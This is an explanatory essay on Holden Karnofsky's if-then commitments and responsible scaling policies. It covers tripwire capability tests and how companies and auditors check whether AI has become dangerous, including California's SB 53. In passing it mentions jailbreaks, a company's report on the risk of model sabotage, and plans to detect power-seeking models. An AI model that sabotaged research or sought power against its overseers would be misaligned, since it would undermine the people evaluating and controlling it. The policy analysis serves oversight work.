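# Holden Karnofsky's If-Then Commitments and the Carnegie Papers on Who Checks Whether AI Has Become Dangerous

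## What is an if-then commitment, and how did Karnofsky come to propose it?

An if-then commitment is a rule, written before a danger exists, that ties a future ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to the protections its developer must have ready by then. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute, explained the idea to newcomers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper from 13 September 2024. He gave the rule this form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." He added that if the mitigations are not ready, the developer must delay the model's release or development until they are. In his example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from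 it.

Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire; companies often call it a capability threshold. In the longer version of his example, the developer of a model that has reached the tripwire may offer it only where even a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or keep a copy. In practice, Karnofsky wrote, this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

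Karnofsky saw two uses for if-then commitments while they were still voluntary. Companies could try them out, discover which parts fail, and build agreement on a version that regulators might later adopt. The commitments could also help companies plan. A developer that expects to reach a tripwire in a certain number of years knows how long it has to staff its security team and find a defense against jailbreaks, the patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own restrictions. This lead time mattered because in 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without making it refuse nearly everything. Anthropic, one of the companies that had made such a commitment, reported that several of its teams had to speed up hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

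The conditional form also lets people support the same rule without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. Those who expect it soon can support the rule because they think the "if" will soon come true and bring the protections with it. Those who expect it late or never can support it because they think it will require little of them beyond some testing. Karnofsky conceded that this would not satisfy everyone. Tests can probably never rule out that a model has a tripwire capability, so someone who thinks the danger is huge and imminent may find any such scheme too lax. Some people on the other side doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of an innovation in advance. The scheme also doesn't fit harms that build up through many small incidents, where there is no single moment to prepare for.

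Karnofsky took the name from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, which the journal Science published in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues proposed if-then commitments as a stopgap that companies should write promptly while governments build the capacity to license the most capable systems and, if necessary, halt them. They said the commitments should be detailed and independently scrutinized. The term has since become standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists if-then commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks.

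### From a playbook to responsible scaling policies

Karnofsky was working toward the idea before it had a name. He co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, which the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard counts among the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), he discussed four kinds of work that might prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend. Under one of them, "standards and monitoring", he sketched a voluntary standard that was effectively an if-then commitment. If a system seems capable of everything it would need to copy itself and survive in the wild, its developer must not deploy it, or build anything significantly larger, without strong assurances. Reputable outsiders would have to test the developer's security by trying to break in. The developer would also have to explain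 publicly why it believes the system is aligned, and take comments.

In a footnote, Karnofsky allowed for three ways to decide whether a system "seems" capable: an auditor's judgment, an internal evaluation that an auditor has stress-tested, or an internal evaluation alone, with the threat of whistleblowers to keep it accurate. These options require very different amounts of trust in the company, and he did not choose among them.

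Karnofsky expected the early standard to be "squishy". A company could pick a lenient auditor or violate the spirit of the rules, and one that abandoned the standard would only have to disclose that it had. He still thought the standard would push the leading companies to be more careful. His larger hope was that a handful of companies regulating themselves would create work for auditors, standard setters and test designers, and that a government that decided to regulate would hire those people and copy what they had built. He said the main danger was that standards might slow down careful companies and let careless ones overtake them.

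That year he took the idea further with ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. Together they worked out and publicly promoted "responsible scaling policies", documents in which a developer states what level of capability its current protections can handle and when it would be too dangerous to go on. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. According to METR, a good policy covers five things: the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, the tests that give early warning, the developer's readiness to pause, and a way for others to verify that the developer keeps its promises. For the most extreme capabilities,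 such as the ability to cause human extinction, a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

METR had made the same appeal to both camps a year before Karnofsky did, with the proviso that the scheme stops development in the right cases "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" Readers worried that METR was offering these policies as a substitute for regulation, so on 26 October 2023 it revised the text to say that it did not intend them as one, "now or in the future".

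Others besides METR's readers had this worry. *Taking control* (2023), written in the weeks before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, argues that "responsible scaling" and other voluntary commitments are insufficient, and that developers of advanced AI should have to supply affirmative evidence of safety. The disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Under an if-then commitment, a company continues until a test gives it reason to stop, whereas the critics wanted it to show that its system was safe. Because the tests were so new, whether a company continued or stopped by default could matter more than exactly where any threshold was set.

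Karnofsky's own opinion was closer to the critics' than his proposal suggests. In *We're Not Ready*, posted on 27 October 2023, he wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would immediately pause general improvements in AI capabilities and the building of the hardware most useful for large training runs, with global regulation to back the pause. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built very advanced systems soon and on something like the current path. He doubted that a campaign for a pause would achieve the one he wanted. It might produce a pause that bound only some countries, or one that banned large training runs but left every other route to progress open, and he was unsure whether such half-measures would help.

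Karnofsky saw responsible scaling policies as a compromise that people with quite different views could accept. He hoped for broad agreement that some conditions would justify a pause, even if the exact conditions were revised later, and he expected this agreement to make well-designed regulation easier to achieve. He added that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves. Some commenters on the post thought he was conceding too much. One cited surveys suggesting that the public already favored a strongly enforced global pause, but another doubted that this support would survive a halt to the chip industry.

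### The first company policies and the Seoul pledge

By then Anthropic had published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a "beta" Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Karnofsky treated all three as examples of if-then commitments, although they differ in how firmly they commit the company to act if the condition is met.

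Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with stricter protections at each level. It committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the matching standard. *Silent Revision* (2026) records the later removal of this wording. OpenAI graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigations, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind listed "critical capability levels" and a range of possible protections, but it would decide case by case which protections went with which level. If a model reached a warning threshold early, Google DeepMind would put it on hold "or implement additional protocols", a looser promise than Anthropic's or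 OpenAI's.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly pledged to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also pledged to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. The text, which Karnofsky reproduces in a note, says the thresholds should be "defined with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as ...". Governments may therefore advise, but each company decides on the thresholds and on whether it is appropriate to ask for advice. By late 2025 the number of signatories had grown to twenty, and eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

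### The move to Carnegie

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for Carnegie on 29 April 2024, a few weeks before the Seoul summit. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* he explained that he no longer did much grantmaking but that people still took him for a funder, with the awkward power that implies, and that his marriage to the president of a major AI company made it more important to clear up his role. He remained on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. Carnegie attracted him because it lay well outside his usual network and had many people who knew international affairs and took AI risk seriously. He described the work itself as a continuation of what he had been doing for over a year. It produced four publications:

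- *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, 13 September 2024: the primer, with the worked example about weapons of mass destruction.
- *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, 10 December 2024: six candidate tripwires and ideas for testing whether a model has reached them.
- *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, 16 December 2024: a defense of publishing rough commitments early and revising them often.
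- *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, 6 January 2025: the evidence that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits.

In the article of 16 December, Karnofsky responded to people who found the company policies vague and thinly justified. He agreed with them, and compared the policies to a "minimum viable product", the rough first version that a technology company releases to learn from its faults. Mature risk management like that of nuclear regulators could take decades to develop for AI, and he thought the realistic alternative to preliminary commitments was to do very little until the risks became clearer. He suggested that critics look instead at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they list as open. He found the companies slow by that measure, with few public revisions so far.

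The January 2025 article explains why not to wait for the science, mostly through a history of benchmarks, the standardized tests that researchers use to compare AI systems with people. For a long time these tests showed what AI could not do. In 2010 the best image-recognition system mislabeled 28.2 percent of the pictures in a well-known contest, while the better of two human annotators mislabeled 5.1 percent. AI beat that human score in 2015. On later tests, AI caught up with people much faster. SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, replaced one that had become obsolete within a year, and AI exceeded its human baseline in two years. On GPQA, a set of science questions on which people with or pursuing doctorates in the field score 65 percent, an AI system reached 59.5 percent four months after publication, and OpenAI's o1 model beat the experts less than three months after that.

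Karnofsky cautioned against reading too much into such scores. The human baseline in the image contest came from two people, and designers tend to pick tasks that are neither trivial nor out of reach for current systems, which partly explains the rapid progress. He also cited other evidence, including the growing commercial use of AI and public bets against it that lost within days or months. By January 2025, when the article appeared, the best systems solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, up from 2 percent.

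Karnofsky's conclusion for policymakers from this record was that, for almost any task a person can do at a computer, there is a real chance that AI will be able to do it within years. Such tasks include automating cyberattacks and advising on weapons. It is hard to regulate a capability that does not exist yet, but waiting until the risk is well understood may mean waiting too long. Nobody can predict from benchmarks which dangerous ability will arrive first, or when. A conditional rule is attractive in large part because it does not need that forecast, but somebody still has to notice when the condition is met.

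Both December 2024 papers end with a notice that the author is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. The web version of the September paper has no such notice, even though it presents both companies' policies as models of the approach. Karnofsky had disclosed the connection eleven months earlier in *We're Not Ready*. When a reader raised it again as he moved to Carnegie, he replied that he had a significant conflict of interest that was not going away, and that people would have to decide for themselves how to weigh it. He also said that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it had any effect. That is plausible if the alternative is no rules at all, but less clear if it is the immediate pause that some of his critics wanted and that he had said he would choose himself.

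## How can anyone tell that a model has reached a tripwire?

In his September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky worked out one tripwire in detail, for advice on weapons of mass destruction, and gave illustrative numbers in the notes. The person seeking advice has a college education but no deep expertise in the field, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky left open how much damage counts as catastrophic. For reference, he cited the Covid-19 pandemic, which by one estimate had cost $13.8 trillion in economic output by 2024.

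Developers also need a way to judge the two protections that the tripwire requires, resistance to misuse and secure weights. For misuse, a "red team" tries to get dangerous help from the model and certifies the protection only if the team fails. For the weights, developers can follow guidelines from the research organization RAND on the security needed against different kinds of attacker, although a single weakness can defeat the other security measures.

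### From an ideal experiment to a set of questions

The most direct test of the tripwire would be to give determined novices basic equipment, the internet and the model, instruct them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that has everything except the model. Nobody can run this experiment, because it would mean making and releasing real weapons. Karnofsky described several easier but less direct substitutes.

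Participants could instead carry out safe laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work. This would still test whether the model helps people with practical work, but it is slow and expensive and requires many participants. If the true success rate is 10 percent, there is about a 12 percent chance that twenty people all fail (0.9 to the twentieth power), so a small trial could miss the danger.

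A human expert could also play the part of a future model, advising some participants over a chat service while others work without help. Such a trial shows which steps are hardest, where advice helps, and whether remote advice makes as much difference as people fear, though it doesn't measure any existing model. Researchers can then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests, such as one that checks whether a model can diagnose a problem from a participant's photo as well as the expert did.

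The easiest test to run is a set of questions about chemistry or biology, and most developers' tests in 2024 were of this kind. Answering questions is much easier than coaching a novice through months of practical work, so a model that can't answer them is unlikely to be a useful coach. A good score leaves open whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold when it tested its Claude 3 models, and a model that reached it would have prompted a discussion with experts and a closer reading of the transcripts.

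A poor score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly, gave it too few tools or did not fine-tune it (train it further for the task). In an October 2024 entry in its policy log, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but judged that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Memorization can cause an overestimate, because a model that saw similar questions during training may answer them well and still be unable to handle a new problem. Test designers therefore try to keep their questions and answers off the public web.

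Developers also need a safety buffer, because a model can pass the tripwire between tests. Anthropic's first policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that accounts for better methods. The company aimed to get a warning about sixfold in effective compute before the real threshold, so that training could safely continue during the tests. In the same October 2024 entry, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer's size with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

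### Choosing tripwires and testing them to the limit

Before December 2024, most proposed tripwires came from company policies that barely explained how the companies had chosen them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky proposed five criteria:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult protections. If a cheap fix exists, developers can simply adopt it now.
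- Without those protections, there is a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion excludes many common worries. For example, AI could make fraud much easier, but Karnofsky expected early incidents to lead banks to improve detection before losses grew large enough to meet the criterion. The dollar figures are less exact than they look. He and his collaborators made rough damage estimates after talking to company teams, government AI safety institutes and subject experts, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of these threats.

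Six candidates came out of this process:

- **Basic chemical and biological weapons production:** advising a nonexpert as well as a human expert could.
- **Advanced chemical and biological weapons development:** raising moderately resourced state programs to the level of a top team.
- **Generalized cyber operations:** raising such a state program to the level of the best intelligence services.
- **Vulnerability discovery and exploitation:** dramatically speeding up the search for valuable software flaws and ways to use them.
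- **Persuasion:** dramatically increasing the number of people whom professional persuaders can sway per dollar.
- **AI research and development:** automating or dramatically accelerating the work of improving AI itself.

For each candidate tripwire, Karnofsky outlined a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that someone could, in principle, run and use within a year or so. He wanted these tests because phrases in company policies such as "meaningfully improved assistance" leave so much room for interpretation. Limit evals also help people design cheaper tests. If a model must be able to pass a cheaper test in order to pass the limit eval, failing the cheaper test is evidence that the model is below the tripwire. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but there would be no harder practical test left to show this. Karnofsky thought developers should then assume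 a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

### Weapons advice, software flaws and automated research

Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer of them would want to. The basic weapons tripwire concerns a model that gives everyone else an expert adviser. Karnofsky thought such a model could plausibly lead to damage on the scale of Covid-19's. In the limit eval, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. He noted that the danger also depends on society's other defenses, and that effective controls on key materials and technologies might reduce it whatever the model can do.

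Karnofsky acknowledged that the case for the tripwire on software flaws is weaker. Software makers can use the same capability to find and patch flaws before attackers do, and an attacker needs much more than one flaw to do serious damage. But a large number of valuable flaws could overwhelm the people who write the patches. He cited the NotPetya attack of 2017, which relied largely on two exploits and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, and thought losses could reach tens of billions of dollars a year if exploits like these became far more common. Testers can't just compare the model with a human expert, because the tripwire lies well beyond what experts can do. In the limit eval, they would instead give vulnerability researchers early access to the model and measure whether the researchers find and exploit flaws significantly faster.

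A model reaches the AI research tripwire if it can do all the tasks of a top company's main research teams, or the equivalent, at a similar total cost. It also reaches the tripwire if, by any mechanism, it makes AI capabilities improve dramatically faster than they did in 2022–2024. Karnofsky estimated that the leading teams had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that a model able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Progress might then be too fast for any other precautions to keep up, and a lead of a few months could become a large advantage in power. He thought the protections should include security against well-resourced foreign spies and a plan for detecting models that seek power for themselves. Developers could test for the capability with samples of real research work, or track whether their models are improving at an accelerating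 rate.

### The first major case: ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic had to apply its own *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy set a threshold close to Karnofsky's basic weapons tripwire: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at this threshold needed the ASL-3 protections against misuse and against theft of its weights by non-state attackers. Anthropic would also treat a model as having passed the threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

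That month Anthropic switched on ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not shown that the risk was high. This was closer to what the critics wanted in 2023, since doubt was now enough to trigger protections, though not to stop development. Nine months later Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort, including a randomized controlled trial whose results were not yet out.

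A large trial published in February 2026 helps explain why such evidence is so hard to get. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site reports giving 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is close to the safe laboratory experiment that Karnofsky described.

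The full results, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), show that 5.2 percent of those with AI (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it (about five). AI did help with one task, growing cells in culture, which took participants less time and fewer attempts. Active Site also reported that the AI group did better in 16 of 17 more detailed comparisons, though this trend was not statistically significant.

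These numbers are weak evidence for either side of the debate. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Some participants hardly used the models, even after four hours of training, so skilled users might have gained more. The trial also lasted eight weeks rather than the six months in Karnofsky's example, and the models it tested were more than half a year old when the results came out.

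*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a question-based experiment from the same month, found a very different result. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy on sets of biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, often close to or beyond the level of human experts. Someone might conclude that novices had become dangerous or that AI made no difference, depending on whether they saw only this experiment or only the laboratory trial.

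### Where the three tripwires stood in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 documents cover all three capabilities. Its *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, gives the company's verdicts and test results. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards. Anthropic released the next version, 5.2, in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews its system card.

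| Karnofsky's tripwire | Anthropic's closest threshold | Verdict by November 2026 | Who made the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic weapons advice | CB-1: meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon | Reached | Anthropic |
| Discovery of software flaws | None in the 2025 policy, which promised "ongoing assessment" | No threshold verdict in the September summary; strong safeguards in use | Anthropic |
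| Automated AI research | AI doubles the pace of overall capabilities progress | Not reached | Anthropic; outsiders dispute it |

A model that reaches CB-1 may not have reached Karnofsky's tripwire, because "meaningful help" may still leave the chance of success well below 10 percent. Anthropic's next threshold, CB-2, concerns a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model fell short of CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the decision depended heavily on tests that people have to run and grade.

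The November tests had the same weakness. Teams of experts used the model to work on demanding scientific scenarios. As quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed its mind.

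For persuasion, another of Karnofsky's candidate tripwires, a lot can depend on how a test result is interpreted. On a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to doubt the test, but they leave it unclear whether the model reached the threshold.

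Anthropic added protections against cyber misuse without a formal tripwire. In June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could use Fable 5's cyber capabilities to cause serious damage if the model had no safeguards. It limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In September it reported the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, based on a set of benchmarks. Karnofsky's limit eval would measure how much faster researchers find flaws with the model's help, which those benchmarks do not measure directly. Anthropic also let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, a use that helps defenders as well as attackers. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations could apply for access to the less restricted version.

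The sharpest disagreement is about AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic's first threshold in this area was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and it decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not do this. It conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and to avoid relying on them alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Later that month it rewrote the policy and based the new threshold on the pace of progress. In September it reported that its latest model remained well below its human researchers and was speeding up research in line with existing trends.

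Two months later METR published a much closer look, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

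METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding that Anthropic had probably met its threshold. She read the threshold as requiring progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Anthropic had told prospective investors that week, in the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, the company judged that its new model had not met the threshold,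 and Mowshowitz objected.

Tripwires are hard to check partly because a doubling can be measured from different baselines and can refer to different quantities. METR's doubling is relative to the preceding twelve months, which need not match the older baseline in Anthropic's policy. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold meant doubling the pace of overall capabilities progress, not the productivity of researchers. Overall progress comes from more training compute and better methods. Cotra estimated that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Her estimate also accounts for the compute researchers need for experiments. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, the required speedup in labor is the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. On those assumptions,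 a threshold based on productivity would have been reached much earlier.

METR had seen evidence that could help settle the matter, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore can't check METR's reasoning in full. Anthropic also decided for itself whether its threshold had been met.

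## Who did the Carnegie papers want to do the checking, and has the law followed?

Karnofsky expected self-assessment to be only a first stage. In his September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he asked how anyone could be sure that a company runs its tests correctly, interprets the results reasonably and puts effective protections in place. He sketched an example timeline in which companies start by checking themselves, outsiders gradually take on more of the checking, and regulation comes last.

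At first, a company's own directors and staff would provide most of the scrutiny. Two existing company policies already discussed telling the board, or the company at large, about key decisions and the reasons for them. Karnofsky thought that with more people watching, someone would be more likely to notice if the company broke its own rules. During the same period, which he put at one to two years, government AI safety institutes could advise on where to set the tripwires and which protections should go with them. The advice would not be binding, but the public could compare it with the rules that for-profit companies had chosen for themselves.

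Outside audits would start to matter one to two years after the paper, along with formal industry standards such as those of ISO, the international standards body. After perhaps two years, some practices might be mature enough for policymakers to turn into regulations. In 2024 Karnofsky thought it was too early for the law to prescribe particular if-then commitments, but that lawmakers could already give companies incentives to write their own.

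He did not think voluntary commitments could keep the risks low in the long run. He doubted they would stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also expected any given capability to become cheaper, so more developers would have it and fewer would follow the same rules. He therefore repeated his 2023 view that "AI developers should be regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves."

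Karnofsky doesn't explain who would have the final say if an auditor concluded that a model had reached a tripwire and the company disagreed, or whether the auditor could hold up a release. His *Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published three months later, sets enforcement and accountability aside, and the other two Carnegie publications don't answer these questions either.

### Rough rules that improve with use

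Karnofsky's December 2024 article on risk management explains why he was willing to start with so little outside control. He contrasted AI with nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, two industries with mature systems for managing risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quantifies the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor core and release radioactivity. The Food and Drug Administration generally requires studies of how a drug affects health measures defined in advance.

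AI has no such short list of things to measure. To assess the weapons risk properly, analysts would need to know which parts of the work an AI system could help with, for which weapons and which actors, and by how much, all for systems that did not exist yet. Karnofsky thought solid answers might be impossible until dangerous systems existed to study. He still opposed delaying either AI development or regulation until risk management had matured, as some people proposed, because the wait could last decades.

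A company can publish a rough policy and revise it as often as it likes, but legislators can't work this way. Every amendment to a law starts a new political fight, and once lawmakers have given an agency power, it is hard to take the power away. Karnofsky suggested three ways around this:

- Lawmakers could push or compel companies to publish risk management practices with certain general features, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to the companies.
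- They could create agencies or institutes that have the money to hire experts but little power at first, for instance only the power to publish advice. Later legislators could give them more power or less, depending partly on how credible they turned out to be.
- They could write general rules about which lawsuits people may bring over actual or imminent harm, and let courts judge each case.

The first option is difficult because an auditor needs something definite to audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organizations, stresses that auditing depends on meaningful standards that companies have strong reasons to meet. If a company promises extra protections once its model gives "meaningfully improved assistance", an auditor can confirm that the company ran its tests and held its meetings, but two competent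 auditors could still disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold. A company that writes its own rules can also make them easy to pass.

Karnofsky did not discuss this problem directly. He defended the vague company policies as first versions, and added that trying out imperfect practices might be the fastest way to gather the data for rigorous ones. This is a good argument for publishing a vague rule, but a much weaker one for trusting an audit of it. His first option therefore works only if companies make their rules more precise before others rely on the audits.

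### From the California Report to SB 53

Other Carnegie authors took up verification after Karnofsky left for Anthropic in January 2025. They focused on California, where many of the leading developers are based. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, in September 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models and put safeguards in place, subject to outside audits, before release. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. After the veto, Newsom sought advice on what to do instead from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment.

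In June 2025 their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any particular bill, but argued that governments should require companies to disclose more and have independent parties check what they disclose. Much of the argument is historical. In both the tobacco and oil industries, the people with the best evidence had a financial reason to misrepresent it. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

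The comparison is limited, because those companies knew what they were hiding. An AI developer may not know what its model can do, as the difficulty of testing for tripwires shows. Bommasani and colleagues address this case by arguing that developers alone can't fully understand such a complex technology, and that outside evaluation can involve far more people with more varied backgrounds. The evaluators also need to be free of commercial and contractual ties to the developer. This condition excludes the contractors whom companies hire to test their models, and an auditor whom the developer selects and pays would have trouble meeting it.

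Evaluators also need permission to test models. Many companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, so a researcher who exposed a flaw risked losing access or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor" to protect good-faith testing.

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in late September 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain its requirements in the Carnegie commentary *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. Most of the law's duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These companies must publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks, protect against them and secure their models. The framework must also cover models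 that only the company's own employees use.

The law doesn't specify the tests or standards, but a company must follow the framework it publishes. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of any covered company's annual revenue.

SB 53 therefore makes a company's own commitments binding without making them stricter. Karnofsky thinks developers should face tighter rules than they would choose, and the law falls short of that, although it does add duties that companies don't set for themselves, such as reporting serious incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 is very close to the first of his three options for lawmakers, except that it doesn't require audits.

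The law nearly required outside audits. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments requiring annual audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The committee also proposed that developers set capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeds one. Singer and Phillips-Robins report that legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote. The law still requires large developers to describe the role of any third-party evaluators in testing a new model.

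Carnegie returned to the law a year later with *Trust but Verify* (2026), a long guide to implementing it, with Scott Singer as lead writer. Under the guide's approach, companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work. This gives governments a larger role than in Karnofsky's early stages, when they would only advise.

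Singer and his coauthors recommend that California strengthen its ability to evaluate AI, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also consider some basic questions unresolved, including how detailed a company's framework has to be. The level of detail largely determines whether a verifier can catch a company breaking its promises.

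The guide's list of contributors shows how hard it is to stay independent in such a small field. By the time the guide came out in November 2026, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, had moved to OpenAI. Michael Chen, another contributor, had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. *Trust but Verify* discloses all three moves and notes that each man did his work on the guide before changing jobs.

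### Audits return in 2026

Illinois was the first of these states to require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July 2026 that requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the law sets rules for audit access and for keeping and publishing the results. The coalition is an advocacy group that gave input on the bill. Virginia, the third state in its account, told a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors. New York has adopted a framework similar to SB 53.

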